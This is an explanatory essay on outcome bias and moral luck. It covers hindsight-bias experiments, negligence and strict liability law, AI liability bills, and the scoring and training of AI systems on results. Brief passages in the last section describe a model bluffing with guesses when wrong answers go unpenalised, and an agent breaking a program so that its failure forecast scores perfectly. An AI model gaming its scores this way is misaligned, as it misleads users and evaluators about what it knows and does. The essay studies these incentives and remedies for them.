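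Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, tested how outcomes affect judgments of a decision in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her fruit pickers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection since then, but this year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on new kitchens for the workers. In one version, the river stays low. In the other, unexpected torrential rain floods the houses overnight, and a worker and his two children die.

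The 169 participants in the first experiment each read one version. Those who read about the deaths gave higher answers to every question.

| | Effect of the bad ending (d) |
|---|---|
| **How likely a flood was** | 0.66 |
| **Whether she lacked good reasons to expect no flood** | 0.78 |
| **Whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (negligence)** | 0.61 |
| **Whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness)** | 0.33 |
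| **How much blame she deserves** | 0.70 |
| **How much punishment she deserves** | 1.18 |

Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect on one answer comes through changes in another. They found that the deaths made a flood seem more foreseeable, which made Ms Russel seem more negligent and so more to blame. Once they accounted for these steps, they could no longer detect a separate effect of the deaths on blame. For punishment, only about a third of the effect came through judgements of probability and negligence, and the rest came directly from the deaths. These findings don't settle whether people should suffer more blame or punishment for bad luck, and a person could favour harsher punishment for worse results without being confused about the risk.

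In the next experiment, 84 people read both versions side by side, with a different farmer in each. About 80% gave the two farmers probabilities within five points of each other, and most blamed them equally, but about half still wanted different punishments. Kneer and Skoczeń conclude that most people don't believe a result should change their opinion of the risk, the negligence or the blame. When a result does change their opinion after they read a single version, they are therefore making a mistake by their own standards.

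This inference isn't quite secure. Readers who see both stories side by side also learn that the two farmers knew the same things and acted in the same way, in which case the result adds nothing to what they know about the decision. Someone who read only about the deaths might reasonably have wondered whether Ms Russel had ignored a warning sign, and could change their answer on seeing both stories without having reasoned badly before.

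### Is some of this reasonable?

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, agree that results affect blame mainly by making people seem more negligent, but they doubt that hindsight bias is the cause. In the story they used, Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although his wife and daughter are away. He fetches a gun, opens his daughter's door, sees a shadow move and fires. The person he kills turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend.

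Most readers probably assume at first, as Garmess did, that there is a burglar upstairs. If the victim is a burglar, they have no reason to question this assumption. If he is a friend, readers see a possibility they had overlooked and realise that Garmess could have called out before firing. Nobes and colleagues regard this as sensible updating on new information. It would also explain why the difference shrinks when people read both endings, since they all then know that the visitor might have been a friend.

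Their second experiment, with 241 participants, supports the view that people don't simply blame whoever is present when something goes wrong. The visitor was either a friend who died or a burglar who escaped unharmed. When Garmess had a gun or a baseball bat, participants thought him more negligent and more blameworthy if the friend died. When he was unarmed and only called out, startling the visitor into falling down the stairs, they rated his negligence and blame very low, and the friend's death made no significant difference. Changing only how carefully Garmess behaved therefore changed how much people blamed him, even when the result was the same. This is evidence against the view, held by some psychologists, that people first decide to blame someone and then call the person negligent to justify it.

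The updating explanation is plausible for Garmess, but it doesn't make the difference between the two verdicts fair. Firing at an unidentified shadow was just as dangerous when the shadow belonged to a burglar, but only readers who learn that it belonged to a friend come to understand the risk better. If this explanation is right, people's main mistake is being too lenient to the lucky Garmess, and the remedy is to judge the lucky and unlucky Garmess by the risk they both took.

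It fits the flood story less well. Every reader knew from the start that the river had flooded two years earlier, so the deaths didn't alert readers to a possibility they had overlooked. And if nobody saw the rain coming, the bad ending gives little reason to think Ms Russel should have. It doesn't fit the roulette gambles at all. The students already knew the exact odds and everything the man knew, and they still thought less of him when he lost.

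Kneer and Machery add in *No luck for moral luck* that even a sound inference about risk might not justify a verdict of negligence. An accident can be evidence that the danger was greater than anyone had supposed, but negligence depends on how the risk appeared at the time of the act. If no reasonable person would have noticed the danger then, learning of it afterwards shouldn't count against the agent.

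### Professional judges

Knowing the outcome can affect how even trained judges assess a decision. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) gave a criminal case to 84 German judges and told only some of them, chosen at random, what harm had followed. Those who knew thought the harm had been more foreseeable, and so they more often found the defendant negligent.

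The judges were about 31 years old on average and had between one and eight years of trial experience, so more senior judges might do better. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked how foreseeable it was that *some* harm would occur, which didn't fit the other results. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that this question was too vague, because judges who knew the outcome would have had that particular harm in mind while the others had to guess. That may be right, but the finding then depends on how people judge one specific chain of events.

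Oeberst and Goeckenjan attribute the judges' hindsight bias to careful reasoning about causes, not to carelessness. People who want to understand why something happened look for the facts that led up to it and give little weight to the facts that pointed the other way. When people are too distracted to search for causes, the bias disappears. If this is right, telling a judge to think harder about a case could strengthen the bias, unless the judge thinks specifically about how events might have turned out differently.

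### What reduces the effect

Explaining hindsight bias to people doesn't seem to reduce it much. Kneer and Skoczeń cite an earlier attempt that failed, and they tested three other remedies on the flood story. One group estimated the risk of a flood before learning what happened. A second read both possible endings and then learned which one was true. A third read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%.

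| | Effect of the bad ending on blame (d) | Effect on punishment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimating the risk first** | 0.56, down from 0.70 | 0.83, down from 1.18 |
| **Reading both possible endings** | 0.48, down from 0.94 | 0.44, down from 1.22 |
| **An expert's stated probability** | 0.38, down from 0.70 | 0.63, down from 1.18 |

The starting figures differ because the experiment with both endings had its own comparison group.

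Estimating the risk first was the weakest remedy. The reduction in blame was small enough to be due to chance, and it didn't appear in a second story, about a driver who speeds through an intersection. Even people who have committed to an estimate apparently revise it once they know the result. Courts could hardly use this method anyway, because everyone in a trial knows from the start that something went wrong.

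Kneer and Skoczeń rank the expert's probability as the best remedy. It reduced the gap in how likely people thought a flood had been from d = 0.66 to 0.10, and left no detectable difference in perceived negligence. Since the expert changed only what people believed about the risk, this is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis that beliefs about risk affect judgments of negligence. But reading both endings reduced differences in blame about as well. In the driving story it did better, leaving no detectable gap in blame, while the expert's probability left a gap of 0.40.

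The two remedies probably work in different ways. Reading both endings reminds people of something they could have thought of themselves. The expert's figure gives them new information, which removes a legitimate reason for treating the result as evidence. Even a perfectly rational reader who didn't know the odds might have stopped distinguishing between the two farmers after reading it. The experiment therefore shows that the remedy works, but not that everything it removed was bias. Some bias remained, since more than half the participants put the chance of a flood above 5% even after reading the expert's figure.

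Stating the probability of a flood makes people more likely to judge the farmer whose workers drowned the same way as the farmer whose workers enjoyed their new kitchens. It doesn't settle whether the decision was sound, since many people would think it negligent to accept a 5% chance of a deadly flood for the sake of new kitchens.

Experts can show hindsight bias too, and Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose them carefully because their figures have so much influence. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving the expert in a medical case only the information that the doctor had at the time, though this wouldn't work for a widely reported case. American lawyers have discussed dividing trials into stages, so that whoever decides about negligence doesn't yet know about the harm. Oeberst and Goeckenjan think this would be impossible in Germany, partly because a negligence offence there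 requires that the act caused a foreseeable harm, so the court has to know what the harm was.

An easier option for organisations that review their own decisions is to record their estimates and reasons when they decide. If Ms Russel had recorded her estimate of the chance of a flood and its source, nobody would have needed to reconstruct it after the deaths. Reviewers would still have to check whether her estimate was reasonable, and they would do this best before learning whether the river flooded.

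## Should a bad result add to blame or to legal liability?

Many people who agree that two farmers ran the same risk still want a harsher punishment for the one whose workers drowned. They seem to think that a death counts against whoever carelessly caused it.

Philosophers usually discuss this question using the example of two drivers who forgot to have their brakes checked. Both cars' brakes fail. One car rolls harmlessly to a stop, and the other kills a child in the road. Many of us are inclined to blame the second driver more, although the only difference is where a child was standing. The child's position is a matter of outcome luck, the part of a result that was outside the agent's control.

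The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) uses the name Control Principle for the idea that we can morally assess people only for what depends on factors they control. Blaming the second driver more heavily conflicts with this principle. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the conflict famous in the 1970s with essays that were both called *Moral Luck*. Nagel describes a truck driver who runs over a child. If the driver was entirely without fault, he will feel terrible but has no reason to reproach himself. If he had neglected the brakes and this contributed to the accident, he will feel to blame for the child's death, and not just for missing a brake check.

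### If luck never changes blame

Michael Zimmerman, who also defends the evidence-relative view of duty, keeps the Control Principle by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. The driver who killed the child is responsible for more things, including the child's death, but both drivers are equally to blame because they were equally careless.

David Enoch supports this position by comparing blame with judgments of rationality. When a basketball coach chooses who takes the last shot of a tied game, we can judge the choice by what the coach knew about the players, whether or not the ball goes in. Enoch thinks we have reason to judge moral conduct in the same way, because how well someone chose predicts their future behaviour better than how one choice turned out.

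Matt Talbert argues from causation that results do not add to blame. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. In one version either bullet alone would have been fatal, and in the other it took both. Theories of causation differ on which version gives each assassin the larger share in causing the death. If results added to blame, we would have to settle that question before we knew how much to blame the assassins, which seems absurd.

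The Control Principle is hard to apply only to results, however. Zimmerman imagines that George shoots Henry over some insults, while Georg would have shot Henrik for the same reason but is deaf and never hears the insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as much to blame as George, although there is nothing Georg is to blame *for*. By the same reasoning, someone who would have collaborated with the Nazis if their employer hadn't moved them to Argentina in 1929 is as blameworthy as a real collaborator. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits that would help her resist a tyrant. She would collaborate if she lived under a tyrant, but she hardly seems as guilty as people who actually collaborated.

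We can agree with Hanna about Jenny and still think the two drivers are equally to blame. Both drivers actually neglected their brakes, whereas Jenny hasn't done anything wrong.

### If results do change blame

The legal philosopher Michael Moore points out that people resent those who cause harm more than those who only risk it, and feel guiltier when they cause harm. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more to blame. He also thinks the Control Principle relies on an odd idea of luck. We wouldn't ordinarily call a gunman lucky for hitting the intended victim, even though a freak gust of wind could have deflected the bullet.

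Michael Otsuka proposes a weaker principle, that people are to blame only if they could have avoided all blame. A driver who takes every precaution and still kills a dog is therefore blameless. A reckless driver could have avoided blame by driving properly, and in Otsuka's view is more to blame if the gamble goes badly. Comparing reckless driving to gambling gives a good reason to make the driver pay for the harm, but it doesn't show that the driver was more at fault, because someone who bets a house and loses it was no more foolish than someone who made the same bet and won.

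Robert Hartman compares three would-be murderers to argue that a bad result can add to blame. Sneezy sneezes and can't pull the trigger. Off-Target fires, but the bullet hits a bird. Bulls-Eye fires and kills. Hartman thinks that Sneezy is less to blame than Off-Target, although only luck separates them, and infers that Off-Target is less to blame than Bulls-Eye. But someone who thinks results are irrelevant to blame can answer that Sneezy, who had planned a murder and was about to commit it, is as much to blame as the other two.

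### What the unlucky driver owes

Williams describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, kills a child. We would expect the driver to feel something a bystander wouldn't, which Williams calls agent-regret, and perhaps to want to make amends to the family. The philosopher Susan Wolf likewise describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what justice requires.

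We can use agent-regret to treat the two careless drivers differently without saying that one was more at fault. Moore objects that if the unlucky driver is right to feel more self-blame, we have no good reason to deny that this driver is more to blame. But agent-regret is appropriate even for the faultless lorry driver, so feeling worse after a death needn't be a sign of greater fault. The appeal to agent-regret seems the most convincing answer because it explains why the unlucky driver should visit the parents and help with the funeral, without implying that neglecting the brakes was any worse because a child was in the road.

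### Do people believe in outcome luck?

Kneer and Machery doubt that there is much of a puzzle, because most people who directly compare a lucky person with an unlucky one don't blame the unlucky one more. In one experiment, 95 people read about two mothers who each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a bath for five minutes to answer the phone. One boy drowns, and the other is still standing there when his mother returns. In another experiment, 320 people read about two toymakers who buy paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and don't test it. One toymaker's puppets kill three children, and the other's are harmless.

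| Share of people who judged the lucky and unlucky agents identically | Mothers | Toymakers |
|---|---|---|
| **How wrong the act was** | 89% | 89% |
| **How blameworthy the agent is** | 87% | 83% |
| **How permissible the act was** | 96% | 90% |
| **How much punishment the agent deserves** | 64% | 55% |

People answered similarly when asked about the general principle. After judging the toymakers, 83% agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally blameworthy, even if one of them, by chance, causes a very bad result.

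These findings are a problem for philosophers who treat the difference in blame as common sense, but they don't prove that the drivers are equally to blame, since the majority could be wrong. All the participants were in the United States, and they always read about the unlucky agent first. The wording may also matter, since Kneer and Machery mention unpublished findings that outcomes influence answers more when researchers ask about "blame" than when they ask who is "blameworthy". A large minority still wanted unequal punishments. Kneer and Machery don't find this puzzling, because punishment has other purposes, such as deterrence.

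### Why punish the unlucky more?

Maximum sentences for bad driving in England and Wales depend heavily on whether anyone dies.

| | Nobody dies | Somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Careless driving** | A fine | Five years in prison |
| **Dangerous driving** | Two years in prison | Life in prison |

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why an offender who is just as dangerous and wicked should be punished less because the harm happened not to occur. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, is consistent with this reasoning for at least some offences, prescribing the same punishment for failed attempts as for completed crimes.

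Henning Jensen offers a practical defence of unequal sentences. He argues that everyone takes some risks, so treating every careless person as harshly as those who do harm would demand more care than people can manage. David Lewis suggested that the lighter punishment of attempted murder could be defended as a kind of lottery. The same reasoning can be applied to careless driving. If one careless driver in 10,000 kills someone and spends two years in prison, all 10,000 ran the same risk of punishment, which averages less than two hours in prison each, although only one of them was imprisoned.

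### Negligence and the price of a precaution

In a civil case, where the injured person sues for compensation, courts usually decide by the foresight standard whether the defendant was at fault. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if

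B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the reduction.

Suppose a flood at Ms Russel's strawberry farm would kill three workers, and a court values the loss at £6 million. She can build a barrier for £20,000 and add pumps for another £40,000.

| | Cost of precautions | Chance of a deadly flood | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
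|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | £0 | 5% | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| **Barrier** | £20,000 | 1% | £60,000 | £80,000 |
| **Barrier and pumps** | £60,000 | 0.6% | £36,000 | £96,000 |

The barrier reduces the expected loss by £240,000, so she would be negligent not to build it. The pumps would reduce it by only another £24,000, which is less than they cost. If she builds the barrier and a flood still gets past it, she has not been negligent.

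Hindsight bias can change this verdict. If knowing about the deaths makes jurors think every probability in the table was twice as high, the pumps seem to save £48,000 for £40,000, and the farmer looks negligent for leaving them out. Doing the calculation can also count against a defendant. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to award higher punitive damages when a company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save.

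Results also affect liability for negligence. A farmer who builds nothing is negligent even in a dry year, but nobody can sue her because nobody has suffered any harm. Courts judge fault by what the defendant could have foreseen, but whether the defendant pays anything, and how much, depends on what happened. Insurance evens out some of this luck. If one careless driver in 10,000 causes £1 million of harm, an insurer can cover the damages by charging all 10,000 drivers £100 each, so the lucky and unlucky drivers pay the same.

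### Rules against hindsight

American courts have an explicit rule against using hindsight to judge police officers accused of excessive force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, went into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham and ignored his explanation, and he came away with a broken foot. The Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". The officer's intentions, good or bad, don't affect whether the force was lawful, so this is an evidence-relative standard.

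Some lower courts later considered only the moment when the officer felt threatened. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), in which an officer jumped onto the doorsill of a moving car and then shot the driver. The Court held that courts must also consider the events leading up to the shot, but it did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts.

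Company directors have more protection. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interests. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was reasonable. Suppose a board can invest $10 million with a 40% chance of getting back $30 million and a 60% chance of losing it all. The investment has an expected value of $12 million, and shareholders who own parts of many companies would want the board to make it. If directors had to pay whenever such an investment failed, they would turn it down.

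The rule doesn't protect directors who fail to inform themselves, even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the board of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share. The shares had been trading at about $38. The directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, but they would owe damages only if the shares had really been worth more than $55. Delaware soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

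### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm has to pay for it even if they took all reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to products with manufacturing defects. Who pays is decided in hindsight, so being held liable doesn't imply that the defendant made a bad decision.

One argument for strict liability is that it gives companies better incentives. Suppose a company's delivery robots make a profit of £2 a trip but cause an average of £3 of harm to bystanders, even with every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, the careful company owes nothing for this harm and keeps running the robots. Under strict liability it loses £1 a trip, so it has to find a safer design or stop. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to apply Hand's formula itself in advance, when it has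 better information than a court will have. Hindsight bias also has less influence on the verdict, because the court needn't decide how probable the harm seemed beforehand.

The other main argument concerns compensation. When a robot injures someone and nobody was careless, either the victim or the company must bear the loss, and the company can insure itself and spread the expense among its customers.

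Strict liability can discourage useful activities, though. If each delivery is also worth £5 more to the customer than its price, the trips do more good than harm, but the company will stop unless it can charge more. Strict liability also gives companies little incentive to prevent disasters larger than they can pay for. If a company with $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $20 million, so it would lose money by spending $50 million to remove the risk.

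### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a standard of care to machines. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. The Act became law in May 2024, but the full scheme depends on further regulations, and the government aims to complete it in the second half of 2027.

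The standard compares overall levels of safety, so a single crash can't show that a vehicle fails it. Suppose careful human drivers would cause ten serious crashes and a self-driving fleet causes six over the same distance. Even if a careful human would have avoided two of those six, the fleet is still safer overall.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in accidents that an insured vehicle causes while driving itself. Victims don't have to prove that the vehicle drove badly, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Britain therefore applies a foresight standard when deciding whether to allow vehicles on the road, and something close to strict liability when they injure people.

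### Reasonable care or strict liability for AI?

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott proposed in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that once a manufacturer shows that its autonomous system is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the system's acts by the negligence standard instead of holding the manufacturer strictly liable. This would reward companies for replacing people with safer machines.

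However, it is hard to say what reasonable care means for a machine. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers asking whether a human who performed the same actions would have broken the law, but objects that AI agents may think and act very differently from humans. Suppose a car's radar detects a child in thick fog, but the car still hits the child. No human driver could have seen the child, so the car did nothing wrong by the standard of a careful human, but it was negligent by the standard of a reasonable system with the same radar.

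Several American proposals combine reasonable care with strict liability. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for harm caused by a failure to exercise reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* reports that the act would also allow strict liability claims and cover harm that occurred before it passed. Covering past harm might compensate more victims, but it can't make past decisions safer. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a similar combination in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, which includes a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) that Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI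 companies.

Other proposals rely more on results. A case for strict liability published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that developers should ask how to make their systems safe, rather than how to stop a state attorney general from proving that their safety plans were inadequate. It also argues that developers should face consequences for smaller harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. This would partly solve the problem of disasters that cause more damage than a company can pay for, because courts could penalise the company while it still had money.

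The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that would add strict liability to negligence law. Developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be liable for five years for catastrophic harm from any later use of it. The strict liability would cover only harm that was "reasonably foreseeable", so courts would still have to decide what a developer could have known.

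| | Basis of liability for harm | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **EU Product Liability Directive** | Defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness | Adopted in 2024; covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| **California's SB 53** | No new liability | Signed in September 2025 |
| **AI LEAD Act** | Reasonable care and strict liability | Introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 |
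| **Blackburn's Trump America AI Act** | Duty of care and strict liability | Released as a discussion draft in March 2026 |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft in the US House as of 4 December 2026 |

The European directive is close to strict liability but still takes foresight into account. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. SB 53 requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious incidents, with civil penalties for violations. But it creates no new liability for harm, according to the office of the bill's author, the California state senator for District 11.

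The SAFE AI Act would go further than SB 53. On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced an outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The outline included civil penalties for companies that break its rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer could then owe a penalty for skipping a required safety measure even if nobody was hurt, and compensation for an accident even if it had followed every rule.

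This liability would be less strict if the final law let developers defend themselves by proving that they took reasonable care. If it doesn't, a company whose model breaks into a stranger's computer system would have to pay for the damage, however carefully it had tested the model. The bill has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

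## Should AI systems be scored and trained on results alone?

Developers test an AI system thousands of times and usually judge it by results, such as whether its answer was right or its code ran. Much of a model's training also uses results. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training program makes the kinds of attempt that earned a high score, or reward, more likely in future.

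Scoring on results alone applies the hindsight standard, but over enough trials it tends to give the same answer as the foresight standard. Suppose an agent can use a tool that succeeds 90% of the time or one that succeeds 60% of the time. In 1,000 runs of each, the first will produce about 900 rewards and the second about 600. Training will therefore favour the better tool without anyone inspecting individual decisions.

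If each tool runs only once, the worse one has a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1) of beating the better one, and the chance of a tie is 58% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4).

| Runs of each tool | Worse tool ahead | Tie | Better tool ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6% | 58% | 36% |
| **10** | 3% | 6% | 92% |
| **50** | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

Smaller differences take far more runs to detect. To tell a 90% tool from an 89% one with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 7,500 runs of each.

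Even a long record can mislead if it contains no example of a rare disaster. Suppose an agent saves a minute each time it deletes old files without checking for a backup, but one deletion in 1,000 destroys work that takes 10,000 minutes to replace. Skipping the check loses about nine minutes each time on average. But 100 trials have a 90% chance of including no disaster, and skipping it will then look better.

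In other cases, nobody can observe the result that matters. If a coding agent redesigns a web page to engage more visitors, that result is whether the new page would do better on average across all users, most of whom haven't seen it. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) calls such a decision correct if it improves the expected outcome, and uses noisy trials to estimate how many of an agent's decisions were correct.

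Their method keeps a running measure of the evidence for each decision. In one version, the tester takes visitors in pairs, showing one the new page and the other the old page. The measure starts at 1. With one choice of settings, the tester multiplies it after each pair by 1.44 if only the visitor to the new page engages, by 0.64 if only the other visitor does, and by 0.96 if both or neither do. If the new page is no better, the measure has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop whenever the evidence looks strong enough. Cho and colleagues combine these measures into upper and lower limits on the share of decisions that were correct.

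This allows for luck in the trials, but not for facts the agent could not have known. If an agent had excellent evidence that visitors would like a change but they turn out to dislike it, the decision still counts as incorrect.

### When guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A wrong answer then scores the same as "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses k, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's credence in its answer is p, the expected score from answering is

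p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is above zero only if p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k).

The table compares two models that each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40, with a 10% chance of being right each time, and the other abstains.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
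| **0** | Any | 64 | 60 |
| **1** | 50% | 28 | 60 |
| **3** | 75% | −44 | 60 |
| **9** | 90% | −260 | 60 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guesser wins, although it gives its users 36 of them. A developer who uses the same scoring to train a model rewards it for bluffing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, sets k at 1. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model got wrong, got only partly right or declined to answer. When the test first appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 points, despite a hallucination rate of 88%.

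By early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 points and a rate of 11%, which imply about 59% right answers and 5% wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that about 22% were wrong. Fable would have beaten Carbon if wrong answers carried no penalty, and the two would have tied at a penalty k of about 0.54.

Some leading models still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had lowered the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% at its maximum effort setting. But a low rate is not evidence of knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September's results for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

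No single value of k suits every use. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, but a wrong dose of a drug might do a hundred times more harm than the right one does good, so recommending a dose would require at least 99% confidence. Scores that combine several tests can also create mixed incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the share of right answers on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the firm's overall index, and avoiding hallucination 5%. If a model gets 60% of the questions right and answers a tenth of the rest wrongly, one more guess is expected to raise the combined score from these two components only if the model is more than about 59% confident in it. The same index gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, which counts only right answers, so guessing is always worthwhile on that test.

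### Scoring a stated probability

A tester who penalizes wrong answers learns only whether a model's confidence was above some threshold. The tester can learn more by asking the model how probable it thinks its answer is, if the scoring gives the model no reason to misstate that probability. A scoring rule is called proper if people or models get the best expected score by reporting their real credence.

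The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model is 70% confident that a program will run.

| Probability the model states | Brier score if the program runs | Brier score if it fails | Expected score |
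|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **70%** | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** |
| **100%** | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For a model that is 70% confident a program will run, stating 100% gives the best score if the program does run, but stating 70% gives the best expected score. More generally, if the model's real credence is p and it states r, its expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest, and therefore best, when r = p.

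Not every plausible rule is proper. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would train the model to exaggerate its confidence.

The Brier score depends on what happens, so a single score is weak evidence of how good the forecast was. Over many forecasts, however, it rewards models whose confidence matches how often they are right. This method scores results, but a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to each event.

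Calibrated probabilities aren't always informative. If 70% of programs run, a model that predicts 70% every time is calibrated, but its forecasts don't help users distinguish one program from another. Its average score will still be worse than that of a model that can tell which programs are likely to run. A more serious problem is that an agent may be able to influence the event it forecasts. If it gives a program a 50% chance of running, its expected Brier score is 0.25, but it could get a perfect 0 by breaking the program and forecasting failure with certainty. Proper scoring rules are therefore safest when the forecaster has no control over the result.

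### Lessons drawn from bad luck

Many agents keep learning after training by writing notes about each task and reading them before the next. If a sound choice fails by chance, the agent may write a note to avoid that choice in the future.

Some earlier evidence suggested that language models, like people, judge by results. In a study by Almeida and colleagues (2024), cited in Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), knowing the outcome changed models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than it changed people's. Nakayashiki tested whether chance results also affect an agent's later choices through the notes it writes.

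The experiment used 256 invented situations, each with a routine job, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log listed how each tool had performed in its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Both cost the same to use.

Nakayashiki scripted a run in which an agent used one of the tools, and chose whether it ended in success or a temporary error. A language model read the script and wrote a lesson from it, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published method for giving agents a memory. A new session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and chose which tool to use first. The note was the lesson from that run, a lesson written as if the run had ended the other way, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084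 valid answers.

One more failure should make little difference when a model has the log. In a sample situation, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs, or 84.2%. Another failure would lower this to 83.8%, still above the other tool's 60.4%.

After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from the failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki tested two changes to the writing instructions as remedies, and the middle two columns of figures in the table give the results.

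| Share choosing the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one | Lesson | Lesson written with a warning | Lesson from a neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 Max** | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| **Mistral Large 4** | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| **Kimi K3** | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
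| **Grok 4.7** | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of all 11** | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

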